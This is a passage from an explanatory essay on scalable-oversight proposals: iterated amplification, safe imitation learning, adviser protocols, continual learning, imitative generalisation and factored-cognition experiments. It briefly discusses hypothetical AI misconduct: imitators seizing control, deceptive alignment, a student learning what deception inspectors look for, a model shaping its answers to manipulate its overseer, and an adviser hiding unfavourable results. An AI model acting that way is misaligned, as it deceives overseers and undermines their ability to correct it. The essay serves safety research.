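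The premise that nobody has ever taken control of humanity narrows to the claim that no team did so while developers were collecting its answers. That is presumably true, but the evidence is a short record of a few people answering questions in an office. Matthew's objection also becomes much stronger, because amplification removes the inability to take control, so inability can no longer explain good behaviour.

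The premise that very few people would accept extinction holds up best, since the same person still heads the team. But it applies to the team only if that person's judgment governs what the team does, and the arguments about misleading messages in HCH give reasons to doubt that.

An imitator also becomes harder to tell from its target. An imitator of an ordinary person would clearly depart from its target if it tried to seize control of the world. But if a student copies a team that designs drugs, a harmful change to a molecule may look normal to everyone outside the team. The premise that an advanced imitator will imitate well is weakest here, because every round makes the team harder to copy.

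Two of their rebuttals are also weaker under amplification. The answer to Branwen assumed that the human author can't write a workable plan for taking over the world, but a late-generation team might be able to. The answer to the attention-director story assumed that the planner's actions never feed back to it through the outside world. In iterated amplification they do, because the person consults the model, and developers then train the model to predict what the person says. Hubinger notes in a footnote that a model that isn't myopic might give simpler and less useful answers to make the person easier to predict. That would do little harm by itself, but such a model would already have learned that its answers change what people do.

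The reply to deceptive alignment mostly still holds, since it concerns how training works and not who is being imitated. The less secure part is Cohen and Hutter's claim that an imitator has no use for beliefs about its own training. Under Hubinger's proposal, the team spends some of its time inspecting models for deception, and a student that learns to copy those inspections needs to know a good deal about how training works and what inspectors look for.

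### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* offers a protection that doesn't require anyone to look inside a model. Its learner, on which Cohen and colleagues based their pessimistic imitator, queries the demonstrator (the person or team it copies) when its leading hypotheses disagree. One hypothesis with bad aims therefore can't cause a harmful action, as long as the true hypothesis is also among the leaders. If the bad one predicts something the demonstrator would never do, the two disagree, so the learner queries the demonstrator, whose response then counts against the bad hypothesis.

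A number α sets which hypotheses count as leading. The learner ranks them by how probable they are given the data, and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total for itself and everything above it. If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, it stays among the leaders forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is thus safer, but it also keeps more hypotheses in play, which means more disagreement and more questions. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and the demonstrator has A possible actions, then

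expected sum of θₜ³ ≤ A · (24/w + 12) / α³

In a toy example, a learner replaces a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The clients leave if the learner's choices stop matching their tastes. The learner considers 531,441 hypotheses, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, about 12,300 steps per run called for a recommendation. The learner asked the agent for help on about 4% of those steps, an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any run.

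The learner did far better than the theorem guarantees. If all hypotheses start out equally probable, the bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how many questions there will be.

For rare disasters, the guarantee depends on whether the demonstrator might ever cause them. If the learner asks with probability θ, the probability that either the learner or the demonstrator takes an action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the demonstrator alone, as long as the true hypothesis is among the leaders. An action that the demonstrator would never take therefore stays impossible. For an action that is merely unlikely, these factors multiply over the steps, so the paper's general bound is weak.

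When the demonstrator is a whole team, the bound gets much worse. If developers keep α at a fixed fraction of w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Each extra bit needed to describe the demonstrator halves w, so ten extra bits multiply the bound by about a trillion. Training on the demonstrator's work beforehand can raise w considerably, but developers would have to repeat this for each new team.

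For a late-generation team, the true hypothesis is a program that does all the team's work, including its calls to the previous model. The learner would have to run this program for every answer, which would use up the compute that distillation is supposed to save. Excluding the program from the learner's hypotheses would reduce the compute needed but remove the guarantee. A practical version would probably compare several neural networks instead. If those networks learned from the same teacher, they might share its hidden traits and so agree in cases where the learner should query the teacher.

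The questions themselves can multiply as well. Suppose that a person spends an hour on each question and makes ten calls to the last model, and that every model passes a share θ of its calls back to a team like the one it learned from. If a call to the last model costs c hours of human work on average, a call to the next one costs

θ · (1 + 10c)

When θ is 4%, as in the restaurant example, the human work per call levels off at about four minutes, no matter how many generations follow. When θ is above 10%, the work grows without limit. At 20%, a call to the fifth model takes more than six hours of human work.

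## Arguments over whether an imitator can keep learning as people do

An imitator that asks for help when it is unsure keeps learning about the person it copies for as long as it runs. People also keep learning about the world. After a year in a new field, a researcher can solve problems in an afternoon that she couldn't have solved when she started. "Continual learning" usually refers to lasting gains of this kind in a system already in use. Without it, an imitator can't build lasting skills through its work as a person can.

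This became a point of dispute in 2025, in a debate over a proposal by the AI safety researchers Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski.

### Slightly smarter advisers

Wyeth considers HCH and other forms of iterated amplification unstable and doomed. He and Demski still alternate between strengthening a person and copying the result, but they strengthen the person with an adviser instead of a team of copies. One round goes as follows:

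1. A person with values worth preserving acts as the principal.
2. Developers train an adviser slightly more intelligent than the principal and reward it for advice that the principal can safely use.
3. The principal consults the adviser under a strict protocol, which settles what to ask and which answers to act on.
4. Developers record what the pair does and train a model to imitate it.
5. This model becomes the principal of the next round and gets a smarter adviser.

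In this protocol, new ability comes from the adviser, which developers may train in any way that works, whereas in iterated amplification it comes from copies of a model that already imitates people. Nothing keeps the adviser close to human judgment, so the protocol has to prevent a bad adviser from doing harm. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, put the contrast with iterated amplification to Wyeth, who accepted it.

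Wyeth and Demski want a proof that the principal, by its own values, can't expect to end up worse off for taking advice. They illustrate this with a gamble in which the principal can either take $6 or draw one of ten locked numbers at random and win $10 if a certain digit is a 1, which happens half the time. Only the adviser can unlock numbers. If it unlocks seven and all of them win, the gamble is worth at least $7 on average, so the principal should take it. If it unlocks only five winners, the principal should probably take the $6, because the adviser may have unlocked all ten and kept quiet about five losers.

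But suppose the principal knows that the other five locks are too hard for the adviser. Then the adviser can't be hiding losers, each of those five numbers has an even chance, and the gamble is worth

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50

Nobody has designed the protocol yet. Wyeth said that most of the mathematics remained to be done, and he put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everyone did everything right. He now doubts that the plan is workable. The $7.50 answer depends on knowing what the adviser could not have worked out. That is very hard to know for a language model, which can carry over the results of a huge amount of calculation from its training.

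Step 4 moves the principal from a brain to a computer. Wyeth's case for the safety of this step relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitating people probably won't lead to extinction. He adds that people who reject the argument could carry out most of the plan without imitation, though this would have an added drawback.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes objected to step 4. He accepted that an imitator might capture very well what a person would say today, but doubted that it could capture how that person would come to understand something new over weeks and months. He said that language models trained purely by imitation are strong in areas that people already understand, but that the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed during use. A single distillation would therefore replace a principal who can learn with one who can't, which he called a "giant and unrecoverable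 step backwards".

The obvious way to let an imitator keep learning is to add a separate learning method, such as reinforcement learning on the results of its work. Byrnes replied that this would restore the ability to learn, but that the safety argument would no longer apply, because it covers only systems trained by imitation. For example, if developers trained a program to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are always nice to the ghosts, and then let it improve by maximising its score, it would soon stop being nice to them.

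The same difficulty affects alignment methods that don't involve imitation. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, warned that many existing techniques assume a single model that doesn't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that people can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. Byrnes added that if a system keeps learning, nobody can measure how good it will be at cybersecurity until it has studied the subject for a long time. An adviser that starts out only slightly smarter than its principal may be much smarter within months.

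Wyeth answered that developers could train the student solely by imitation, using better algorithms that keep the imitation faithful for longer. People learn, so a good enough copy of a person would also learn in the way people do. He expected this approach to face much the same obstacles as continual learning in language models generally.

### From Elo 2500 to Elo 3500

Byrnes replied that, by the same reasoning, a good enough imitation of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, should learn as AlphaZero does. In his test case, developers let AlphaZero train by playing itself until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then stop. They show a standard neural network how AlphaZero's play developed during that training. The network must then continue the improvement from 2500 to 3500, with its weights fixed and without playing itself.

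That is a very large gap, since a player rated 3500 should score about 99.7% against one rated 2500. Byrnes felt strongly that the network would fail. He said it is easy to copy AlphaZero at any one stage but hard to copy the process that takes it from one stage to the next. He considers a person's progress from confusion to expertise hard to copy for the same reason.

Wyeth first agreed that the network would certainly fail. Byrnes then asked why a future imitator would do better at continuing human science beyond its training data. Wyeth said he had been thinking of current systems, and that a future imitator could pass if it had a simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have. This changes the test, because Byrnes had ruled out further play. They seem to agree that the system has to practise as well as watch, but they dispute whether a system that practises can still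 be a pure imitator.

Gwern Branwen thought Byrnes overestimated how hard it is to put search into a neural network. A language model can write out a Go position, with a value for every point on the board, in a few hundred tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). Its context window, the text it can take into account at once, might hold 200,000 tokens, or about 200 positions. The model could therefore examine the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each (196 positions), then write down better values. Training on those values would improve the model's first guess next time.

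Branwen conceded that his scheme would probably be much less efficient than AlphaZero. Byrnes did not particularly disagree with him. He had only meant that something must change the weights, and Branwen's scheme does change them. The scheme shows that a language model could manage without a separate search program, but not that imitation is enough, because the model learns from its own search and no longer from a person.

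### Linear algebra in the context window

In March 2026 Byrnes gave the argument a more general form. Suppose developers train a transformer, the standard design for language models, to imitate another program as it learns an Atari game from scratch over a million moves, and then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes grants that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would keep improving just as the program would, since it would identify the program's learning algorithm and run it. A real transformer can only use the fixed-weight computation that comes closest to this. In his view, the only practical way to find the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, and developers who do that are running the learning algorithm itself.

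Byrnes doubts the common hope that a long context window could take the place of changing weights. He imagines that developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks into the trained model's context window. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books or develop the subject further.

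His reason is that a transformer chooses each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and nothing flows from a later layer back to an earlier one. The concepts in the textbook build on one another. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. If a network with 100 layers needed ten of them for each new concept, it could follow a chain of at most ten concepts. It starts on the next token with the same weights, so the textbook is as unintelligible as before. By contrast, a student's brain changes as she studies the book over a month, and by the third week she can understand sentences that were gibberish in the first.

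Iterated amplification has a similar weakness even before distillation, because the people in HCH also rely on written notes to pass on what they have learned. Even if insight can be broken into steps, a reader may need months to absorb them.

One commenter replied that the limit on layers applies only to a single token. A model can write out the results of its later layers as text, which its early layers then take as input. It also stores the activations (intermediate results) from every token it has processed, and the commenter argued that these can serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Another reader pointed out that the first layers can use only the stored activations of other early layers. The commenter agreed, but thought that the written text might be enough.

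Byrnes answered that the notes just make the textbook longer. The book presumably already explains that one can think of a matrix as a linear transformation, and that explanation didn't help.

The main question is whether a note can be easier to absorb than the ideas it summarises. A model can keep building on its ideas if it can put ten layers' worth of understanding into a sentence that takes one layer to absorb, but it gains nothing if the sentence takes as many layers as the ideas themselves. The commenter accepted that current models would fail the linear algebra test, and that Byrnes would be right if no possible text were good enough. He had become slightly less confident that a good enough text exists, but still found it plausible. He suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, but wasn't sure that ordinary pretraining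 would, which leaves the case for a purely imitative student rather weak.

Others blamed the transformer rather than imitation. Byrnes agreed that a network with a large enough changing memory could, in principle, carry out another system's learning steps inside that memory. But he didn't believe training would ever find such a solution, or that the solution would run at an acceptable cost.

### An imitator with a human way of learning

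Wyeth also agreed that learning in the context window, without changes to the weights, probably wouldn't be enough. But he said this view had made his predictions worse. He now weakly preferred to bet that modest changes would be enough, such as occasionally retraining a model on its own reasoning.

Wyeth also conceded that an imitator can't pick up continual learning from nothing, so developers would need a powerful learning algorithm to begin with. Imitation would then adjust that algorithm until it learned as a particular person learns. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, if human learning is among the algorithms that the developers are searching through. But he saw no need for advisers in that case, because developers could run a million copies of a person called Joe at 100 times normal speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth answered that nobody has lived for a thousand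 years, so it isn't clear what a faithful copy of Joe would be like after that long. He also wanted a plan that could eventually go beyond human ability.

This version is the best answer to the dilemma, because records of people would determine how the student learns as well as what it says at the start. It would be expensive to train, though. If developers needed 10,000 examples of people learning something over three months, collecting them would take 2,500 years of human work.

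A faithful copy would also change its mind as people do. One reader of the proposal said they had freed themselves from a lot of conditioning and state propaganda and were now quite unaligned with their past self. If a copy of someone changed that much after a year of study, developers would have to decide whether it had drifted or had changed as the person would have.

### What the experiments can test

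Work on "algorithm distillation" comes closest to testing Byrnes's claim. Researchers train a network to imitate the whole record of another program's learning, then freeze the network's weights and see whether it keeps improving. A commenter cited an experiment in which the network improved much faster than the program it imitated. Byrnes suspected that the network had been trained on a longer run of the program's learning than the experiment's graph showed, in which case it may have learned how to do the task rather than how to learn. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph but still thought, with less confidence than before, that the network's results on unfamiliar tasks might show real learning.

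Byrnes proposed that researchers stop recording the teacher well before it reaches its best performance, then check whether the student goes beyond anything it was shown. He found it suspicious that the papers he had read didn't report such a test. On a much smaller scale, another commenter trained a network to imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps, and reported that it kept learning successfully up to step 100. An imitator can apparently pick up a learning rule and run it for longer than it did in training, at least when the rule is a few lines of arithmetic.

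AI companies are pursuing continual learning by any method that works. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying he has "some evidence" that the problem is easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues) still described how to make language models learn continually as the field's next question, and observed that researchers largely treat it as a matter of managing context. Byrnes had complained about much the same thing, because keeping track of information is not the same as building new knowledge.

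*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent research that models may soon keep learning through changes to their weights, and warns that much alignment work assumes frozen weights. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has trained one network to turn a document almost instantly into a small adjustment to another network's weights. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has used reinforcement learning to update its model from customers' use as often as every five hours. If continual learning arrives through reinforcement learning, it will confirm the second half of Byrnes's dilemma and leave the first half untested.

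Mathematics seems a natural place to look for new concepts. In the 2026 discussion, Byrnes said mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had achieved impressive results without coming up with useful new conceptual frames. AI mathematics has moved quickly since, so that judgment is weak evidence now. A commenter pointed to a newly published system whose success suggested that a closed group of models might teach itself new ideas, but admitted that it probably hadn't demonstrated this. Byrnes noted that the system relied on a program called Lean to check whether its proofs were valid. People did mathematics for a very long time without such a program. He then left the argument, saying that time would tell.

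Even an impressive result from a leading model wouldn't settle what imitation alone can achieve, because developers typically train these models by imitation first and by reinforcement learning afterwards. Byrnes also makes a broader claim, that no kind of training can make a network with fixed weights learn as people do over months. If such a model developed a new branch of mathematics entirely within its context window, that would refute the broader claim, but it wouldn't show that a purely imitative student could do the same. Testing that would require running the linear algebra experiment on a model trained only by imitation, and as far as Byrnes knew, nobody had done so.

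### Letting people judge what a model has learned

Imitative generalisation is meant to avoid the problem by putting what a model learns from data into a form that people can judge. Christiano proposed the idea in 2020. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

Suppose that a labelled dataset D is too large for anyone to read, and that people need answers to new questions of a somewhat different kind. Ordinary training finds some pattern that fits D and extends it to the new questions in whatever way suits the network. Imitative generalisation instead searches for a set of written assumptions, z, that people find plausible and that would lead them to the right answers on D. It chooses the z that maximises

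log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every question x in D and its known answer y. Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the assumptions before seeing any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that the person would give to the answer y if they took z to be true.

People can't make millions of such judgments, so models learn to predict them from samples. The search uses these models to find the best assumptions, z*. People then use z* to answer a sample of the new questions, and a final model learns to imitate their answers. Each model works on the kind of question it was trained on, and people generalize from the old questions to the new ones.

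In Barnes's example, D contains photographs of dogs. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. One candidate for z describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is the rule that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half has many white pixels. Both fit D perfectly, and a neural network may well learn the rule about white pixels. If a person finds the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as that rule, the description scores higher by log(1,000), or 6.9 nats, and is selected. People who read that description can then recognise a husky on grass.

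That lead stays the same as D grows, but the evidence accumulates. If a few wrong labels made the white-pixel rule fit better by an average of 0.01 nats per photograph, 700 photographs would be enough to reverse the result. So human judgment mainly matters when the rules fit the data about equally well.

Imitative generalisation responds to half of Byrnes's dilemma, because the lessons from the data go into a text that people can inspect, and reward doesn't shape how people apply them. The other half remains, and Christiano acknowledged that forecasts made this way wouldn't be as good as those of a person who had spent years practising on the data. He hoped to make up the difference with amplification. z could then be a library that no single person reads, and a team of people and models would look up the relevant parts. But a team, rather than one person, would then judge whether the library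 is plausible, so all the earlier doubts about such teams apply.

Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is hard because small changes to a text, unlike small changes to weights, don't give a smooth signal of improvement. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People learn to recognise dog breeds more easily from pictures than from descriptions, and it's unclear what instructions would let anyone predict how a protein folds.

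z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, so that people could leave low-level vision to the network. The notes might be wrong, however. A network whose snow detector has the label "husky detector" fits D just as well. A person would have to notice from the network's structure that ears, tail and coat play no part in the verdict. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the whole idea as an instructive exercise and not as a complete plan that might or might not work.

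The final model, like any other student model, may also have failures too rare for training to reveal. When a commenter raised this, Christiano agreed that the method only controls the average quality of answers and that developers would need something else to deal with rare failures. He still considered the method progress, because without it people wouldn't know enough to tell whether an answer was good or bad.

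## Experiments in splitting tasks up and training on the answers

Imitative generalisation, like the rest of the scheme, assumes that a group can do difficult work when each member sees only a small part of it. Researchers can test that assumption without any AI by having people take the place of the copies. Ought began running such tests in 2018.

The tree in Ought's *Factored Cognition* resembles HCH, and each person in it gets 15 minutes and up to 100 assistants. Ought wanted to know which tasks the tree could not do, no matter how many layers it had. Ought also had a practical reason to study small tasks. Developers need records of people thinking to train a model on how people think, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to have people deliberate in explicit steps with little context.

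### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

Ought built a web app called Mosaic, in which participants answered questions by splitting them up recursively, as in HCH. A second app, Relay, dropped the recursive structure so that Ought could see which strategies people came up with themselves. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes both as exploratory work that wasn't meant to produce substantial evidence.

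In a relay, the first player works on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and leaves notes for the second player, who does the same for the third. One puzzle considered for the game starts from 41,063,625, which is the cube of 345. Two other arrangements of its digits are also cubes, making three in all. The players have to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes.

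The solution depends on one idea, which is to sort the digits of every cube so that different arrangements of the same digits become identical. A short program can then look for a sorted string that comes up five times, and it finds 127,035,954,683, the cube of 5,027. A player can finish within ten minutes after thinking of this, but otherwise has very little to pass on.

The groups found such puzzles hard. One participant, commenting on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading them took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when somebody had already isolated a piece of work, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Another participant said that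 people kept repeating one another's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn.

One of the organisers reasonably thought the relay provided little evidence about the larger question, because the difficulty could have come from the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software. Still, according to both accounts, what went wrong was that players could hand over a task they had already defined but not an understanding of the problem.

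### Judging an argument without seeing all of it

According to *Progress Update October 2019* (2019), Ought had stopped asking participants to split up a task and was instead asking them to split up the evaluation of an expert's work. More than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week. Evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one, and approval-based amplification requires evaluation.

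In these trials, a judge who couldn't read a whole text chose between the answers of an honest expert and a malicious one, and could pass sub-questions to other judges. Ought set the trials up as a game and expected people to develop good strategies once they had rules and feedback. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that they didn't, and that nobody had yet shown the method to work reliably.

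The most detailed results come from a simpler trial, which Ought (2020) ran on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges never saw the review or the whole argument. Some saw the main claim and its sub-claims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim and its quotations.

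An argument passed only if every step passed, so judges could easily reject arguments for true claims. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so if judges had an independent 85% chance of accepting each sound step, they would accept a wholly sound argument only about half the time.

Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so they weren't relying on what they already knew. With the full two-level arguments and the best settings, judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims (42%) and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 91% of the claims they accepted were true. With quotations but no sub-claims, they accepted 36% of the true claims, and 82% of the claims they accepted were true. Ought noted that it couldn't tell from the data whether the two versions really differ, so the trial is not evidence that more splitting helps.

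The researchers also chose the settings after seeing the data, and the results depend heavily on them. For each step, they ranked the judges' estimates and used the one at a chosen position. The best result came from using almost the lowest estimate and accepting a step if it was above 23%, which in effect gave the most sceptical judge a veto. When they used the estimate a quarter of the way up and required 50%, the judges accepted 9 false arguments and rejected 12 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and were mostly too trusting; their average estimate for most false claims was above 50%. Because the judges shared a bias towards believing what they read, a majority vote, the remedy for errors in an ideal tree, would have worked badly here.

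Some of the mistakes show the problems with giving each person only a fragment. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Elsewhere the review makes clear that they are in their twenties, but the evidence is spread over some 5,000 characters, and the second expert had to answer with a quotation of about 200. In another case, the sub-claims established that the reviewer was glad a banned film was spreading and that the film made political statements, but not that the reviewer was glad about those statements. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because a quotation from the review can't show that something is missing from an argument.

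True claims failed for a related reason. One review described a woman's bad week at length, and the paragraph as a whole made it clear that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence did. Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help with both problems but hadn't tried them. It hoped eventually to show that five-level arguments work better than two-level ones. A reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* later asked whether it was the project's final update, since the results weren't very conclusive and the reader had found nothing newer. By September 2022 Ought was releasing tools for writing programs that chain together calls to language models.

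### Wentworth's case against splitting problems up

In 2022 John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argued that the relay had failed as anyone with experience of companies should have expected. He called his essay a one-sided rant, harsher than his considered view, but the argument is serious. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders say that everyone in it is trying to help, and he replied that most real bureaucrats are too. In his view, bureaucracies work badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to define where one person's job ends and another's begins.

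One of his examples is a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, and so has to work with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. An owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually get a better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong financial reasons to close this gap for centuries but haven't found a general way to do it.

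Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But a safety strategy that relies on splitting works only if nearly every problem it is used on can be split, including all the sub-problems, and a single one that can't be split can ruin the result. He also excludes cases where one member of the group does the whole job, since a hundred people can always match one person that way. The test is whether they can match one person when nobody does a large share of the work.

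A commenter with engineering experience explained why such sharing fails. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to one another until they all understand much of the whole. The best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm, which nobody will see unless they know about both. The commenter expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

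Wei Dai, although sceptical of HCH himself, thought the comparison with companies was not a strong argument against it. He pointed out that in economists' models, most of the inefficiency of organisations comes from people having different interests, which copies of one person don't have. Wentworth answered that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared their aims and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house whose members trusted each other completely during the pandemic but still spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price worked because it showed how much each activity was worth to someone, which is hard to find out even among friends. Wei Dai granted that finding such things out takes work, but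 replied that an ideal tree has unlimited free labour, and he still saw no argument that this and shared aims together would not be enough.

Before anyone played, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted that the relay would fail. He guessed that the puzzle about cubes would take a relay team over 50 times as long as it would take him, or more than 250 hours, which would require more than 1,500 players at ten minutes each. He would have been considerably more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes. He also pointed out that if every member of the team is the same model, developers can work out an elaborate set of procedures once and every copy will know it, whereas a company has to teach each employee. Wentworth found this the most convincing reply, but said that if so much depends on it, researchers should already be testing it on people. He was less impressed by Shah's point that a hundred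 rounds with two sub-questions each would approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰, because organisations usually get worse as they grow.

Both sides had expected the relay to fail, so the failure shouldn't change either side's view much. A more informative trial would give each member of a practised team half an hour, and the team would use procedures it had refined over months. Even then, a negative result might not settle the matter. In an earlier discussion, a supporter of the scheme agreed that it could work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with people, for instance by having participants who hadn't read a textbook solve its hardest exercise. That may be true, but it leaves supporters relying on experiments with models.

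### A script in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, using five small computational problems that each have a simple rule for splitting any question. In one, the student is given a shuffle σ of 64 items, as a list of where each item goes, and has to work out where item x ends up after k shuffles. For k = 50, the script that stands in for the person H splits the question into where x is after 25 shuffles and then where the item in that position is after another 25. A question about 25 shuffles becomes two questions about 12 and one look at the list. The splitting stops at questions about two or three shuffles, which the script can answer from the list alone.

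The other problems were finding the shortest path in a network of 64 points, working out the value of a variable from a chain of 64 definitions, finding the label of a point's group, and adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*. To solve the last problem, the script replaced the first star with a 0, then with a 1, and added the two answers, much as the people in the formula tree asked two children about x.

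The model that imitated the script had a much easier job than the student, because it only had to pick sub-questions and combine replies. It needed between 6,000 demonstrations (for the chain of definitions) and 24,000 (for shortest paths). For comparison, the researchers trained models directly on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. The student in the amplification runs never saw those answers but still learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest increase in training steps and about twice the computation per question.

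The shuffling task shows how each generation builds on the one before, although training wasn't divided into separate rounds. Questions about 32 to 63 shuffles depend on answers about 16 to 31, and so on down through five levels. At each level, the student was always a little less accurate than the team it copied. The team at the next level was a little less accurate still, because it needed several correct answers from the student. The errors didn't overwhelm the result, probably because the student was capable of learning these tasks, so further training at one level could reduce the copying error before it did much damage at the next.

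The script also answered with a question mark when the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive, which a proof-writing team might not do. The student learned to predict these question marks too, so its training data included an honest answer for when it couldn't follow the team.

The experiment shows that a student can learn from targets that change during training, with no outside measure of success, at least when there is a flawless way to split the question. It leaves out human judgment because the script doesn't need a way to determine what counts as a good answer. Christiano and colleagues had to make sure that the training questions covered every sub-question the script might generate, which is easy for shuffles and much harder for transit systems.

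With language models, researchers could try splitting questions without training anything. In *Factored Cognition*, the research group EleutherAI gave nested arithmetic expressions to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 either answered directly or worked through the expression in several steps.

| Levels of nesting | Correct in several steps | Correct when answering directly |
|---|---|---|
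| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Splitting improved accuracy at every level, and by a larger factor on harder expressions. But accuracy with splitting also fell quickly as the expressions got harder, because each extra step added another chance of error. There was no training stage between levels to reduce the error rate of individual steps.

### Summarising a book from its summaries

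In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which averaged over 100,000 words, using feedback from people who hadn't read them. A program cut each book into passages and the model summarised each one. The program then joined neighbouring summaries and the model summarised those, repeating this until one summary was left. If each step shortened the text tenfold, a novel of 100,000 words would shrink to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100.

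People trained the model by imitation, writing summaries for it to copy, and by comparing pairs of its own summaries and choosing the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser to write summaries that the second model scored highly. To judge a summary of several chapters, a person read the model's earlier summaries of those chapters instead of the chapters themselves. People thus used the model's earlier work to supervise its later work, as an amplified overseer is meant to do, and could give feedback in minutes on a book that takes many hours to read.

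For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The books were too recent to have been in GPT-3's training data. About 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, which was about the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% got a 5. Many of the model's summaries listed events without connecting them into a story.

Copying human demonstrations got the model started, but once it was reasonably good, training on human preference comparisons improved it more for the same amount of human effort. The best system therefore used approval-based amplification, not imitation. This supports Christiano's and Ought's reasons for moving towards approval. It also means that the most successful use of real human judgment in this line of work lacked the guarantee that Hubinger wanted from pure copying.

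Splitting the text in a fixed way had a drawback similar to the problem with the film reviews. If a detail in the third chapter matters only because of the last one, the model may leave it out of the first summary and then can't restore it at higher levels. People judging those levels wouldn't notice, since they see only the summaries. But anyone who doubted a sentence in the final summary could trace it down through the levels to a passage in the book. This practical form of anchoring survived because the model kept using the whole tree, and nobody trained a student to summarise the book in one go.

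### Models that call themselves

By 2025 models could choose how to split a task. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced recursive language models, in which a long text stays outside the model's context window, in a programming session. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, sends the pieces to further model calls and combines the results. This let models handle texts up to about 100 times longer than their context windows. In the main experiments the further calls couldn't make calls of their own, so there was only one level of calls below the top model.

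The three researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work in this way. It learned from about 1,000 transcripts in which a far larger model had split up long texts, and it scored about 28% higher on average than it had before. This is distillation by imitation, but it differs from the 2018 experiment in what the student copies. The student in 2018 learned to give the final answer and dropped the steps. Here the student learned the steps and still has to carry them out each time. It is therefore closer to the strongest sense of "imitative", in which an answer comes about through steps that one can follow. The steps are those of another model, though, and no person judged them. The researchers selected transcripts from tasks with known answers, so a mechanical score decided which ones were good enough to copy. (What else a student may pick up from its teacher's transcripts is a separate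 matter.)

LADDER, a method Toby Simonds and Akira Yoshiyama published in 2025, moves further from imitation. A model that can't solve a hard integral writes easier versions of it, and easier versions of those, until it reaches some it can solve. It then practises on the whole collection, starting with the easy ones. A program checks each answer by computing the integral numerically, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct ones. A small Llama model went from solving 1% of a set of undergraduate integrals to 82%. A larger model trained this way got 73% on the qualifying exam of MIT's yearly integration contest, and 90% when it could also practise on variants of each exam question before answering it.

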